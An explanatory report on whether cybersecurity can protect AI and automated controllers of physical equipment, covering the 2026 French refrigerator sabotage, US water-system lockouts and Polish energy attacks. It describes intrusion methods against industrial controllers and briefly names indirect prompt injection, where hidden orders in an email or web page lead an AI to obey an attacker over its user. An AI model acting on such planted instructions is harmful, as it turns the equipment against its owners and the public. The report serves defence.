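# Can cybersecurity protect AI systems that control connected devices?

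## How AI controls devices and where attackers get in

Artificial intelligence (AI) now operates physical equipment. It adjusts the heating in office buildings, steers robots and drones, and helps utilities decide which machines to repair first. Much of this equipment belongs to the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of physical objects that contain a computer, connect to a network, and sense or act on their surroundings. Factories, power plants and waterworks use operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that run physical processes rather than office tasks such as email and payroll. Cybersecurity aims to keep all these systems under the control of the people entitled to control them. It is far from clear that it can do so when an AI gives the commands and a hostile state, a group of activists or a lone attacker tries to take control.

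Good design alone is not enough to protect an AI system from attackers. An accurate, well-tested heating controller with no bugs will still let the pipes freeze if a stranger logs in and lowers the target temperature, or if a forged reading shows a cold room as warm. Attackers who sabotaged refrigerators in France through the internet in 2026 interfered with ordinary automation rather than AI. But an AI acts through the same kinds of controllers, valves and motors, so an attacker who takes control of those can bypass the AI.

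### The control loop

Automated devices work by repeating a cycle. A sensor measures something, and a network carries the measurement to a controller, which compares it with a target. The controller then sends a command to an actuator, the part that acts on the world, such as a valve, motor, heater or lock. The sensor measures the result, and the cycle starts again.

When a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and its sensor reads 18, the controller switches the boiler on, then switches it off once the reading rises above 20. A smart thermostat adds a connection that lets the owner change the target from a phone, often through the manufacturer's servers.

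A waterworks does the same on a larger scale, a comparison that Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* also makes. The controller there is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads water pressure, chemistry and tank levels and operates pumps, valves and alarms. It also reports to a central computer, where staff watch a dashboard and send commands back by wire, radio, mobile network or internet. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, many with very few employees. A remote connection saves someone a drive to a distant pump at night, but it is also something attackers can look for.

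An error in such a loop is worse than an error on a screen because the physical process carries on. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI with a body, points out that physical dynamics can amplify a failure before anything corrects it. For example, a pump that receives a false reading of an empty tank keeps pumping after the tank is full.

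Where the controller does its computing also matters. *Cyber Security in IoT/IIoT and AI Integration* (Ben Khelifa, 2026) contrasts cloud computing, in which the device sends its data to a distant data centre and waits for the answer, with edge computing, in which a machine at or near the device decides within milliseconds. The cloud offers far more computing power, but it adds delay and a longer path to defend.

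### Three roles for AI

How much an attacker gains by taking over an AI depends mostly on which of three positions the AI occupies relative to this loop.

AI can advise a person who operates the equipment. Automation World's *Leveraging AI To Close Knowledge Gaps* gives the example of an operator who asks why the pressure at the top of a column has been climbing all shift. A good system answers that a steam trap is fouled, lists the causes it has ruled out and shows the source of each part of the answer. The operator then decides what to do, so an attacker who corrupts the advice must still get the operator to believe it. This offers protection as long as operators can tell good advice from bad, but they may lose that skill. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other US and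 foreign agencies, warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the ability to run equipment without it.

AI can also set targets for a conventional controller. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) shows how this works for distillation, the separation of liquids by boiling. The AI checks the process at intervals and proposes new target values, called setpoints. A software gate copies a simulation of the plant, runs the proposal forward in time and tests the outcome against a fixed list of limits. If the proposal would break a limit, the gate substitutes another value. The ordinary controller, which the designers left unchanged, acts only after this check. Someone who took control of the AI could choose only among targets that the gate accepts. However, the gate is only as reliable as its list of limits and its simulation, and if the simulation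 starts from forged measurements, the gate will approve the wrong targets. The design has also not yet been shown to work on a second kind of process.

The AI can also command the actuators directly, as in a robot or a self-driving car. Some recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a spoken or written request into movements. The usual chatbot safeguards help little here because they screen language, and Feng and colleagues note that a request with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous motion.

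Large language models, the kind behind chatbots, are poorly suited to controlling industrial plants directly. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) gives two reasons: a model in the cloud responds with a variable delay, and using one means sending sensitive plant data off site. The paper therefore explores small models with a validator that checks their output. CISA advises operators to limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop, and says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in such plants.

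Surveys rarely sort AI by these roles, so one has to infer how common each is from similar categories. The nearest figures come from Deloitte's *AI in Manufacturing 2026*, a survey of more than 140 manufacturers. It gives 42 percent for machine learning, which Deloitte associates with prediction, 40 percent for generative and agentic AI, which it associates mainly with decision support, and 18 percent for "physical AI" and closed-loop systems, which act on the process. The figures add up to 100, so they may be shares of reported uses rather than of firms, and the last category combines AI that sets targets with AI that moves machinery. Under either interpretation of the percentages, manufacturers seem to use AI much more for advice than for control.

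HiveMQ's *Accelerating Industrial AI in 2026* similarly found that only 7 percent of respondents had AI in most of their core processes, while 36 percent were running pilots and 32 percent were doing research without concrete plans. Yet 67 percent named agentic AI and autonomous operations among their priorities for the year. HiveMQ and Deloitte both sell services to this market, so neither has an obvious motive to understate adoption.

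Power companies also use AI mainly in advisory roles, such as ranking maintenance jobs and forecasting demand, according to Wilden (2026) in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, and why. That would be a problem after a fault and a more serious one after an attack. AI has more direct control in buildings. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes AI that already adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings without human approval, and a second kind that shifts demand to cheaper hours, for instance by waiting until evening to start a washing machine.

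Only 0.9 percent of EU enterprises used autonomous robots, vehicles or drones in 2023, according to official EU figures republished by IEU Monitoring. That number is probably out of date, since the share of EU firms using any kind of AI rose from 8.1 percent in 2023 to 20 percent in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*.

### Who attacks

A hostile state has more resources than any other attacker. It can pay specialists for years, buy the same controllers as its target to rehearse on, and break in long before it plans to act. Its aim may be espionage, coercion or preparing an attack for use in a war. CIO Influence's *Dragos OT Cybersecurity Report*, a press release from the industrial security company Dragos, reports that intruders are now mapping control loops, which means learning which controller drives which machine and what readings it should receive.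 It also links a newly identified group to Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation that the US government attributes to China. Dragos sells protection against such intrusions, but the behaviour it describes makes sense mainly for an attacker who can wait, because a map of a control loop brings in no money when it is stolen.

A hacktivist is an attacker with a political motive who claims not to act for any state. Hacktivists usually have limited resources and little patience, and they want attention more than any particular target. They therefore tend to attack whatever is easy to reach and likely to make the news, such as a town's pump.

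A lone attacker has only their own time and freely available tools. The motive may be curiosity, money or a grudge. Most lone attackers give up after their first few attempts fail, but a former employee whose password still works already has access.

In practice, these categories overlap. Some hacktivist groups are fronts that a state runs so that it can deny responsibility. After hackers tried to take over water controllers in several US states in July 2026, the first suspects were groups allegedly aligned with Iran, but the government had not blamed anyone when Homeland Security News Wire described the attacks. Ransomware gangs, which disable computers and demand payment, fit none of the three categories well because they are organised like businesses and have little or no political motive. Yet *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*, an article on a 2025 survey of industrial control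 systems (ICS) by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, traces 37.9 percent of the reported incidents to ransomware. Defenders seldom know who is attacking them, so it is more useful to ask how skilled and patient an attacker their defences can withstand than to ask who the attacker is.

### What correct code promises

Code is correct if it does exactly what its specification requires. Engineers can test for correctness, and for some programs they can prove it with formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof. Correctness matters for security because many break-ins exploit a programming mistake, such as one that lets a message overrun the memory set aside for it and allows the sender to take over the machine.

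But the promise reaches only as far as the specification. "If the reading is below the target, turn on the heat" is a complete rule for a thermostat, and a program can follow it perfectly. The rule contains nothing about who set the target or whether the reading is true. With AI the gap is wider. The program that runs a neural network can be flawless, in that it multiplies and adds the right numbers in the right order, while nobody has written down in full what the network ought to do in every situation. At least six ways in remain open when every line of code is correct:

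- Stolen credentials: an attacker logs in with an employee's real password, and the controller executes the commands as its specification requires.
- Exposed interfaces: anyone on the internet can reach the control page of the device, which may ask for a factory password or for none at all.
- False sensor data: forged measurements lead the controller to take a harmful action by its own correct rules, an attack known as false data injection.
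- Hostile instructions: an attacker hides orders in an email or web page that an AI reads, and the AI follows them in place of its user's, which is called indirect prompt injection.
- Altered hardware or model: a tampered chip, a changed value in memory or poisoned training data changes the result, while the source code stays as it was.
- A compromised supplier: the attack arrives in an update or through a maintenance connection that the owner has good reason to trust.

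Several of these are common. In the SANS survey, half of the incidents began with unauthorised access from outside, often through maintenance contractors' remote connections. Sensor data can also be false without an attacker. Feng and colleagues observe that a hostile laser pulse and an accidental reflection can cause the same failure in a robot's laser scanner (LiDAR). Engineers traditionally treat the pulse as a security problem, because it is a deliberate attack, and the reflection as a safety problem, because it is an accident.

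### The basic defences

Authentication means checking that a person or machine giving an order is who it claims to be, using a password, a cryptographic key or, better, two independent proofs. According to Ben Khelifa, many IoT devices leave the factory with default or easily guessed passwords that owners rarely change, and if the connection is unencrypted, an attacker who intercepts it can insert commands. Industry has also been slow to improve authentication, and fewer than 15 percent of the organisations in the SANS survey had advanced controls on remote access. Authentication does not stop an AI from following an attacker's instructions, because the AI is still logged in under its own valid name when it carries them out.

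Segmentation divides a network so that a break-in to one part does not reach the others. CISA recommends that a plant push data out to the AI, ideally over a one-way link, and give it no standing access back in. This suits an AI that only advises, but one that sets targets or commands machinery needs a way in, so the more the AI controls, the less of this protection its owner can have. The SANS Institute reports that the same intrusions were slower, easier to notice and easier to manage in well-structured networks. It sells training in building such networks and gives no figure for the difference, but the claim is plausible because each barrier slows an attacker and creates another chance to detect them.

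Least privilege gives each person, program or AI only the access that its task needs. An AI that forecasts repairs needs to read vibration data but not to write to a controller. One that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks may need to change it only within a narrow range. The principle is based on the assumption that something will eventually fool the AI, and it limits the harm that can result. It is therefore one of the few defences that help against every item in the list above.

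Patching replaces flawed software with a repaired version. It fixes incorrect code but does little about other weaknesses, such as stolen passwords. Devices are also harder to patch than laptops. Many IoT products never receive updates, and the operator of a chemical plant cannot restart a controller whenever a supplier publishes a fix. Attackers might also tamper with the updates that suppliers deliver.

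Safe failure applies after the other defenses have failed. Designers make the process settle into a harmless state when a part breaks or behaves strangely. CISA asks operators to set thresholds in advance at which a plant drops the AI and returns to conventional automation or manual control. The harmless state depends on the process. A heater should switch off, but a cooling pump or hospital ventilator must keep running, so an attacker can do harm just by triggering a shutdown.

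Some evidence suggests that this kind of preparation limits damage more than it prevents break-ins. In the same 2025 survey, the SANS Institute found that regulated sites had incidents about as often as others but suffered almost 50 percent fewer financial and safety consequences. Regulated sites may also be larger and better funded, which could explain part of the difference.

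## Refrigerators and water pumps sabotaged through the internet in 2026

On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets, butchers and food factories and used them to heat the stock. No AI controlled this equipment. HeadTopics' *2026年の冷凍チェーン攻撃* (2026) explains that in a typical supermarket, a central computer called a system manager supervises the controllers in every display case and cold room. The attackers sent their commands through system managers.

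### How freezers became heaters

Moisture from the air freezes onto a freezer's cooling coil and blocks the airflow, so the controller periodically pauses the cooling and warms the coil until the ice melts. Shops usually schedule this defrosting at night. The controller's settings determine when defrosting starts, how long it lasts and at what temperature it stops, and a technician can change them remotely.

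The attackers also altered the defrosting settings to produce high temperatures, according to the French government's report on the attack, quoted in ABC News' *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (2026). Intermarché's parent company reported equipment at 50 °C for six hours, according to Diario TI's *Un ataque informático rompe la cadena de frío en supermercados de Francia* (2026). At a supermarket near Bordeaux, attackers raised a freezer setting from −22 °C to 150 °C. A technician there saw several settings change every second, Infosecurity Magazine reported, which suggests that a script rather than a person was making the changes.

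The attackers did much of the damage with defrosting, a function that every freezer needs. Amir Preminger, chief technology officer of the industrial security company Claroty, told Infosecurity Magazine that the attack did not look sophisticated, but that nobody starts a defrost by mistyping a value. Whoever planned it wanted that effect and knew how to get it. The code that warmed the coils may have met its specification, but it had no rule against a target temperature of 150 °C, presumably because nobody who wrote the specification expected an owner to set one.

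Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026) reports that the attackers also disabled automated alerts. If they did, that would help to explain how food could sit at 50 °C for six hours. Few people are in a shop at night to notice a warm freezer.

At least 15 fires broke out. One supermarket owner estimated the national losses at tens of millions of euros, according to *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is one person's guess, but it fits the few figures from individual shops. In Haguenau, in Alsace, an Intermarché and a Super U together lost €270,000 of goods, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major French Supermarket Chains Hit by Cyber-Attack*. If all 700 sites had lost that much per shop, the total would be about €95 million. The real figure is probably lower, since the 700 include small butchers with much less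 to lose.

On the same night, the attackers tampered with Schneider Electric equipment at several small hydroelectric plants. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, called the effects there moderate, according to Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026).

### The blood banks

Another wave hit more than 100 businesses on 1–2 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Action After Danfoss Reveals Critical Flaw* reports that they were in at least 12 European countries. That night someone also changed the settings of cold rooms at three sites of the Établissement français du sang (EFS), the French national blood service. The rooms held donor samples and frozen plasma, some of it for transfusion.

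Clubic's *Des hackers de la honte ont réglé des chambres de l'Établissement français* reports that attackers set the target temperature to 110 °C in rooms meant to stay at −30 °C at the French blood service (EFS). No room got that hot, contrary to headlines about blood banks at 110 °C. An on-call technician saw the temperatures rising during the night. Staff then regained control of some units, shut others down and moved their contents. The EFS lost no blood products.

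The attackers got in through Coolworld, a company that supplied and maintained the EFS's cold rooms, and Coolworld blamed a component from another supplier. No one has reported that the EFS itself did anything as careless as leaving a control page open to strangers. A separate monitoring system that did not depend on Coolworld saved the plasma, according to the deputy director of the EFS, quoted in Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Des chambres froides de l’Établissement français du sang victimes d’une cyberattaque*. The comparison with the supermarkets is not quite fair, because three sites with a technician on call are easier to rescue than 700 shops on a Sunday night, but the blood service received the same kind of command as the shops and kept its stock.

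### How the attackers got in

No published account establishes how the attackers got in. Suspicion fell early on two flaws in the AK-SM 800A, a system manager from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. Claroty's *Freeze the Controller, Defrost the Food* had described them two months before the attack. The first was a hidden login on the controller's web page that accepted a "code of the day", calculated from the date, in place of the owner's password. Claroty's researchers worked out the calculation and could then log in as administrator. The second was a settings field whose contents the device passed unchecked to its operating system, so an intruder who had logged in could run their own commands. Claroty also demonstrated in August 2026 that a hijacked controller could stop cooling while reporting false temperatures.

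The manufacturer probably added the hidden login deliberately, and Claroty thinks it was for support or maintenance. If so, the login was part of the intended design, and a mathematical proof that the program met its specification would not have ruled out the back door. The unchecked settings field, however, is an ordinary programming mistake of the kind that such proofs can catch.

Danfoss had released fixes for both flaws in 2025, but it described the login problem far more mildly than Claroty later did. Danfoss (2025) warned that an attacker could generate a report disclosing usernames, store names and internal network addresses. A shop owner who read only that notice might reasonably have put off the update because the leak seemed minor.

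Danfoss said the attacks primarily affected the AK-SM800 (end of life in 2021), the AK-SC355 (phased out in 2016), and newer AK-SM800A units with outdated software, according to IT-Online's *Cybersecurity hack caused supermarket fridges to heat up* (2026). This account suits Danfoss because it leaves the owners responsible, but internet scans support part of it. On the day of the attack, 74 percent of the Danfoss control panels that the search company Censys could reach in France ran software that did not include all the 2025 fixes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *France: Internet-Exposed Danfoss Controllers Drop 71% After Attack*.

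Updated units were also vulnerable. Carlo Meijer of the Dutch consultancy Midnight Blue found six more flaws in the AK-SM800A in under an hour, as Network Security Magazine's *Six Unpatched Danfoss Refrigeration Controller Flaws Could Allow Remote Takeover Without Login* reported in November. He read the software by hand, without AI. The flaws were present in what was then the latest version, and they allow a stranger to take over the controller without logging in. Nobody has confirmed that the October attackers used them, according to Mynavi News' *冷蔵・冷凍設備の制御装置に6件の脆弱性、認証なしで乗っ取りの恐れ* (2026). CISA has since added four Danfoss flaws, including one that still has no patch, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, according to Doyle's *Unpatched Danfoss AK-SM Flaw CVE-2026-129713 Added to CISA KEV*. Such a listing does not show which attack used which flaw.

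Flaws in Danfoss products cannot fully explain the October attacks, because the attackers also hit controllers from Copeland and its Italian brand Dixell, which run different software. Claroty had reported 23 vulnerabilities in those controllers to CISA, including one that lets an intruder skip the password check, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers abuse refrigeration controllers to send spam and route proxy traffic* (2026). The attackers probably had several ways in, but all the victims had a control page that anyone on the internet could open.

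Such pages were easy to find. According to Claroty's article, 2,765 AK-SM 800A systems were exposed worldwide, and Censys found 2,991 Danfoss panels on 11 October, of which 1,825 were in France. These are counts of panels that a stranger could reach, whether or not they had an exploitable flaw, a distinction that Infosecurity Magazine also makes. The concentration in France may be one reason the first attack happened there.

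There had been earlier warnings. Safety Detective (2019) showed that a stranger could defrost a supermarket display case online with a default username and password. Danfoss recorded attacks in 2022 on 16 supermarkets in Russia and 40 shops in Israel, according to a company technical bulletin cited by Diario TI. In 2025, CISA told owners in *Danfoss AK-SM 8xxA Series* to make sure that nobody could reach these controllers from the internet.

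### Why shops connect their freezers and rarely update them

European food safety rules require supermarkets to keep timestamped temperature records and to have an alarm for abnormal rises. Infosecurity Magazine gives this as the main reason their refrigerators are connected to the internet. Contracts and insurance policies often require remote monitoring too. Remote access also lets refrigeration contractors, who may each look after dozens of shops, avoid many trips.

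Controlling equipment remotely doesn't require a control page that anyone on the internet can open, but that is the cheapest way to set it up. HeadTopics describes controllers that reach the internet through a basic 4G modem, outside the retailer's own network. The retailer's firewall doesn't protect these devices, and its IT staff may have no record of them.

Several obstacles can keep a security update from reaching such a controller. Manufacturers no longer write updates for the oldest models. When an update does exist, installing it can mean taking the refrigeration offline, and somebody has to decide that this is worth the trouble. The manufacturer, installer, maintenance company and shop all help look after the device, so each can assume that another is responsible for security. A security hole also doesn't stop the controller from keeping food cold, so the shop may see no need for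 an update.

The security company SecurityScorecard found refrigeration controllers that appeared to be sending spam, and others that relayed strangers' internet traffic. It has not linked this activity to the sabotage, and it rates its overall confidence as low to medium. According to Help Net Security, the company says intruders can use a controller for weeks or months because no security team watches it.

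After the October attack, the number of exposed Danfoss panels in France fell from 1,825 to 537 in three days. Panels with old and new software disappeared from view at about the same rate, whereas updates would have increased the share running current software. Censys concluded that most owners were taking the controllers off the internet rather than patching them, and it approved of this response.

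Elsewhere the count fell only from 1,166 to 966. The November attacks then hit mainly countries outside France, such as Belgium, Sweden and Ireland. Owners there had three weeks' notice, and many seem not to have acted on it. This doesn't prove that slow disconnection caused the attacks, since the attackers may have had other reasons to move on.

### Water systems in Minnesota

Attackers had exploited the same weakness earlier in the year in a campaign against American waterworks. In July 2026 they hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, and over the month they targeted more than 100 exposed systems. Operators could no longer log in to their own equipment, and some communities had to tell residents to boil their water. Utilities do this when they can't be sure the water is safe, such as after a loss of pressure that might let dirt into the pipes. It does not mean that anyone has poisoned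 the water. Here, too, the targets were ordinary controllers without AI.

The lockouts were simple to carry out. Cyware, a security company, describes attackers who turned on password protection in controllers that had never had a password. The owners then needed a password that only the attackers knew. Like defrosting, password protection is a legitimate function, and whoever sets it up first chooses the password. Cyware therefore advises operators to treat an unexpected password prompt on a controller as a sign of a break-in.

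The same company cites an FBI observation that may explain how attackers compromised so many utilities at once. Small waterworks often hire an outside firm, called an integrator, to install and connect their controllers. If the integrator sets up every customer's network the same way, an attacker who gets into one can repeat the method on the rest.

The water industry had also received warnings in time. CISA had been reporting attacks on American PLCs since spring in *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. On 22 July the agency extended its warning to cover Schneider Electric and Siemens controllers as well as Rockwell Automation's. It also reported that attackers had copied project files, according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026). A project file holds a controller's program and configuration,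 so an attacker can use it to learn which pump fills which tank and at what level it stops, and then prepare a much more precise attack than a lockout.

Attackers exploited a flaw in Rockwell's Logix controllers that lets an intruder bypass the login. The flaw has been public since 2021, but Tenable notes that there is no patch from the manufacturer, so owners can only limit who can reach the controllers.

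The waterworks recovered by returning to manual operation. Someone drives to the pump station, reads the gauges and works the pumps and valves by hand until a technician restores the controller. Manual operation works for water systems because the process is slow, and a full storage tank gives staff some hours to get there. Staff must also be able to run the plant without a screen, a skill they may lose once they rely on AI.

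Manual operation is much less useful against the refrigerator attacks. A technician can disconnect a freezer from its system manager, but only after someone has noticed the problem, and the ice cream can melt while the technician drives to the site.

### The case against Iran

On 9 November France blamed Iran. France's Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre, which brings together ANSSI, the military cyber command and the intelligence services, named a unit called Shahid Kaveh. The unit belongs to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The United States and Iran had been at war since February. The Paris prosecutor opened an investigation and requested arrest warrants for three men, and France summoned the Iranian ambassador.

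Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques, les infrastructures industrielles françaises* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the evidence. The infrastructure behind the October attack was also used to search for exposed Schneider Electric equipment, and France attributes a similar search the previous April to the Shahid Kaveh unit. CyberbanNews, a propaganda channel that France associates with the unit, publicised the sabotage on 13 October. Investigators also found traces of Farsi in the attackers' systems.

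Anyone can leave a few words of Farsi on a server, and a propaganda channel can praise an attack it had no part in. Shared infrastructure is stronger evidence because it is harder to fake, but outsiders cannot check how firmly France has tied the earlier searches to the unit. Reuters could not establish exactly how the French reached their conclusion. Three people told Reuters that Microsoft had privately linked Iran to the attacks at least two weeks before the announcement. If Microsoft used its own data, its finding is useful separate evidence, and together with the unit's record it makes Iranian responsibility likely.

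Iran's foreign ministry called the accusations "baseless and biased". It added that the French government could not even control refrigerator temperatures and was looking for a foreigner to blame. Iran routinely denies such operations, so the denial is little evidence either way.

The French accusation does not extend to the November wave or the blood banks, according to Computer Crime Research Center's *France Attributes Supermarket Refrigeration Sabotage to Iran's IRGC* (2026), though some of the coverage blurred these limits. Lebanon24's *استهدفوا أنظمة التبريد بـ700 موقع فرنسي.. فرنسا تنشر صور 3 إيرانيين متهمين* (2026) reports that before the accusation, some media had suspected two pro-Russian groups and the Kremlin had denied any involvement. The American cases are even less certain. Most experts believe the attacks on the waterworks had some link to Iran, Montana Public Radio reports,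 but as of early November the US government had not officially said so. The Pentagon was also investigating refrigerators that failed at half a dozen or more military shops in August, but had not publicly confirmed that anyone hacked them.

### Front groups

Shahid Kaveh seldom acts under its own name. The French report lists several supposedly independent hacker groups as its fronts, the best known of which is CyberAv3ngers. A front group lets the state publicly celebrate an attack while denying responsibility for it. DomainTools' *Iran's Intelligence Group 13* (2025) profiles one team inside Shahid Kaveh and describes an organisation that combines industrial sabotage with psychological warfare. Another of the front groups, Cyber Isnaad Front, claimed an attack on an Israeli food plant in the spring of 2026. In early October, shortly before the French freezers warmed up, it released a video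 about that attack with a taunt in French.

CyberAv3ngers became widely known in November 2023, when it broke into Israeli-made controllers at American waterworks. Many of the controllers still had their factory passwords. The group put political messages on the screens, which looked like the work of amateurs. A year later Claroty published an analysis of malware it attributed to the same group. The malware was built to run on routers, cameras, PLCs and fuel systems from many manufacturers, according to SC Media's *Iranian malware linked to recent attacks on US, Israeli infrastructure*. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La France accuse l'Iran d'avoir saboté les frigos de 700 supermarchés* (2026), France says the unit has had scripts for controlling Siemens and Rockwell equipment since June 2024.

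In April 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that the attackers appear to have installed FactoryTalk, Rockwell's own engineering software, on rented servers, according to a summary by zabuqasem (2026) in *Threat Brief*. Unit 42 did not observe the software directly, but it had good grounds for the inference, because the servers had an unusual combination of open network ports that matched the ones FactoryTalk uses. If the inference is right, the attackers could send commands to a Rockwell controller with the same tool that its legitimate engineers use. A controller without further checks cannot distinguish the attackers' commands from the engineers'. Unit 42 counted about 5,600 internet addresses worldwide with exposed Rockwell equipment.

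No single attack needed great skill. But working for three years on the same kinds of equipment, from several manufacturers, took money and patience, and few volunteers have either.

### Hacktivists without an obvious sponsor

More than 100 groups have claimed to take part in the conflict around Iran as independent hacktivists. In *Permanent Attrition and the Shifting Grey-Zone in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), CYFIRMA judges that they matter much less than the handful of groups that states run or use as fronts, and that they often exaggerate their successes or recycle old ones. CYFIRMA sells intelligence about such threats, so it has little to gain from calling most of them unimportant.

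Still, people without an obvious state sponsor sometimes tamper with physical equipment. An October 2025 alert from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security described three such cases, blaming hacktivists and naming no government. Intruders changed the pressure values at a water facility, which worsened service to its community. At an oil and gas company, they tampered with a tank gauge and set off false alarms. On a farm, they changed the temperature and humidity in a grain-drying silo, which could have become dangerous if not caught in time.

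In a December 2025 advisory, CISA, the FBI and agencies from other countries described pro-Russian hacktivists in similar terms. These groups look for remote-desktop connections with weak passwords that let them see and click on an operator's screen. They attack whatever they find and often do not understand the process it controls. Operators usually lose their view of the process for a while and have to run it by hand. The advisory also linked two of the groups, Cyber Army of Russia Reborn and NoName057(16), to the Russian state, so some groups that behave like amateurs have state help.

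These attacks differed from the French one mainly in scale and preparation. Hacktivists find one silo by chance and change a setting. The people behind the October attack had found hundreds of sites and worked out which settings would do the most damage, and they changed them all in one night, probably with scripts. Both kinds of attacker got in through equipment that its owners had left reachable from the internet, so owners can guard against both by closing that route.

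### What simple measures would have stopped

Taking the control pages off the public internet would probably have prevented most of the damage in French shops and many of the lockouts at American waterworks. Owners can still connect remotely through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that lets in only people with the right credentials. This protects even old or flawed controllers, because strangers can't reach the login page. It also costs little compared with a lorryload of spoiled meat. However, a shop may have to negotiate the change first, because cutting off its maintenance company without warning could break its contract or its insurance terms.

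Better passwords would have helped less. They would have kept CyberAv3ngers out of many waterworks in 2023, and they are a good defence against hacktivists who try the factory default. But they don't stop attackers who use a hidden login that ignores the owner's password, or the flaws that Midnight Blue found. Updates help only when they are available, and Danfoss said on 20 November that a fix for its newest critical flaw would have to wait for a later version.

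Resetting a controller after an attack is not enough. CERT-FR, the emergency response team at ANSSI, warned on 12 October that attackers would break in again if owners changed nothing else, according to Mynavi News' *フランスのスーパー350店超にサイバー攻撃、冷蔵庫内が50度に上昇* (2026). On the AK-SM800A, an intruder can also plant code that survives both a factory reset and an update, because the device does not check at start-up that its software is genuine.

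In case an attacker gets in anyway, five US agencies recommend safe limits on the devices below the central controller and alerts for any deviation, according to Help Net Security's *US agencies warn attackers are targeting refrigeration systems that protect food* (2026). A display case that rejects every target above, say, 10 °C would not have followed the order to heat to 150. An attacker could still spoil the food, though more slowly, by stopping the cooling or choosing the warmest permitted setting. Defrosting needs its own limits on temperature and duration because it has to exceed the normal temperature range to work.

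A VPN would not necessarily have protected the blood banks, because the attackers came in through a supplier whose equipment was supposed to have access. Anyone who steals a maintenance company's credentials can use the same encrypted connection as its technicians. Some owners try to reduce the risk by accepting connections only from the maintenance company's network addresses, but an attacker already inside that company's network would pass the check. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre advises owners to use this restriction only as a stopgap, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Cyber Threats to Refrigeration Systems*.

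A shop's best cheap protection against that attacker is probably a thermometer with its own alarm and no connection to the refrigeration controller. False readings from the controller would not affect it, and changing the controller's settings would not silence it. Someone would still have to answer the alarm at any hour, know how to switch the unit to manual, and have room in another freezer.

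## Polish power plants and falsified grid measurements

A VPN keeps strangers away from a controller, but attackers can target the VPN device itself. On 29 December 2025, attackers got into at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms through their VPN devices and destroyed control equipment. The same day, during a period of frost and snowstorms, they attacked a manufacturing company and two combined heat and power plants, which generate electricity and heat nearby homes. The attackers targeted conventional computers and controllers that were not run by AI.

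### How the attackers entered the wind and solar farms

*Energy Sector Incident Report*, by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber emergency teams, says that every farm used a single device as both VPN and firewall. At every farm, anyone on the internet could reach the device's login page, and a password alone was enough to get in. Some of these devices had also had known security flaws for long periods. The attackers reset all of them to factory settings that day, which erased the logs, so investigators cannot tell whether they got in with a stolen password or through a flaw. Companies in this industry often reuse the same accounts and passwords at many sites, which may explain how one break-in led to 30.

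Many of the farms had divided their networks into segments. This didn't help much, because the firewall enforced the division and the attackers had administrator rights on it, so they could give themselves access to every segment.

They then attacked the substation where each farm connects to the grid. These substations usually have no staff, so the grid operator monitors and controls them through a remote terminal unit (RTU), a device that reports measurements and passes on commands. Most of the farms had Hitachi RTUs with a default account that still worked. The attackers used it to upload corrupted firmware (the device's built-in software), which made the RTUs crash and restart endlessly. On another manufacturer's RTUs, they logged in with the default password and deleted all the files. They also reset the adapters that connect older equipment to the network, then changed the adapters'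 passwords and network addresses to slow down repairs. In two cases they disabled protection relays, which detect electrical faults and isolate them.

Some of the Hitachi RTUs could check new firmware for a valid digital signature, but owners had to switch this check on, and none had. Switching it on might not have been enough, because the check had a flaw that let an intruder bypass it.

Changing the default password protected some computers. The attackers used a password set at installation to wipe several of the Windows computers on which staff view a substation's status. Where someone had changed the password, the attackers tried to break the new one, failed, and left the computer undamaged.

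The wind turbines and solar panels kept producing electricity throughout. An RTU carries information and commands between the farm and the grid operator, and the farm can generate without it. The operator could no longer monitor the sites or control them remotely. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation as well, but reports that losing all 30 sites at once would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

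An attack on far more sites might have a greater effect. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* calls the Polish attack the first major coordinated attack on small, scattered power producers. The company, which took part in the response, points out that such sites have tight budgets, depend on remote connections and often fall below the size at which security regulations apply. Many also share a standard configuration, as small American waterworks with the same integrator may do. The attack on 30 Polish wind and solar farms supports the company's argument. An AI that coordinated hundreds of small generators would need a connection to each of them and would have the same problem.

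### The two heat and power plants

The larger plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers. Intruders explored its network between March and July 2025, stole its database of user accounts, and showed particular interest in computers in the industrial control system. More intrusions followed late in the year. CERT Polska thinks the same people were likely behind both sets of intrusions but could not confirm it.

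On 29 December the attackers used the company's own system for managing Windows computers to distribute a wiper, a program that destroys files. The antivirus software did not detect it, but another security program stopped it using decoy files that trigger an alarm when anything begins to alter them. By then the wiper was already running on more than 100 machines. The attackers changed it slightly and tried again the same day, without success. They also overwrote data by hand on the disks of at least one server, but the heat supply was not interrupted.

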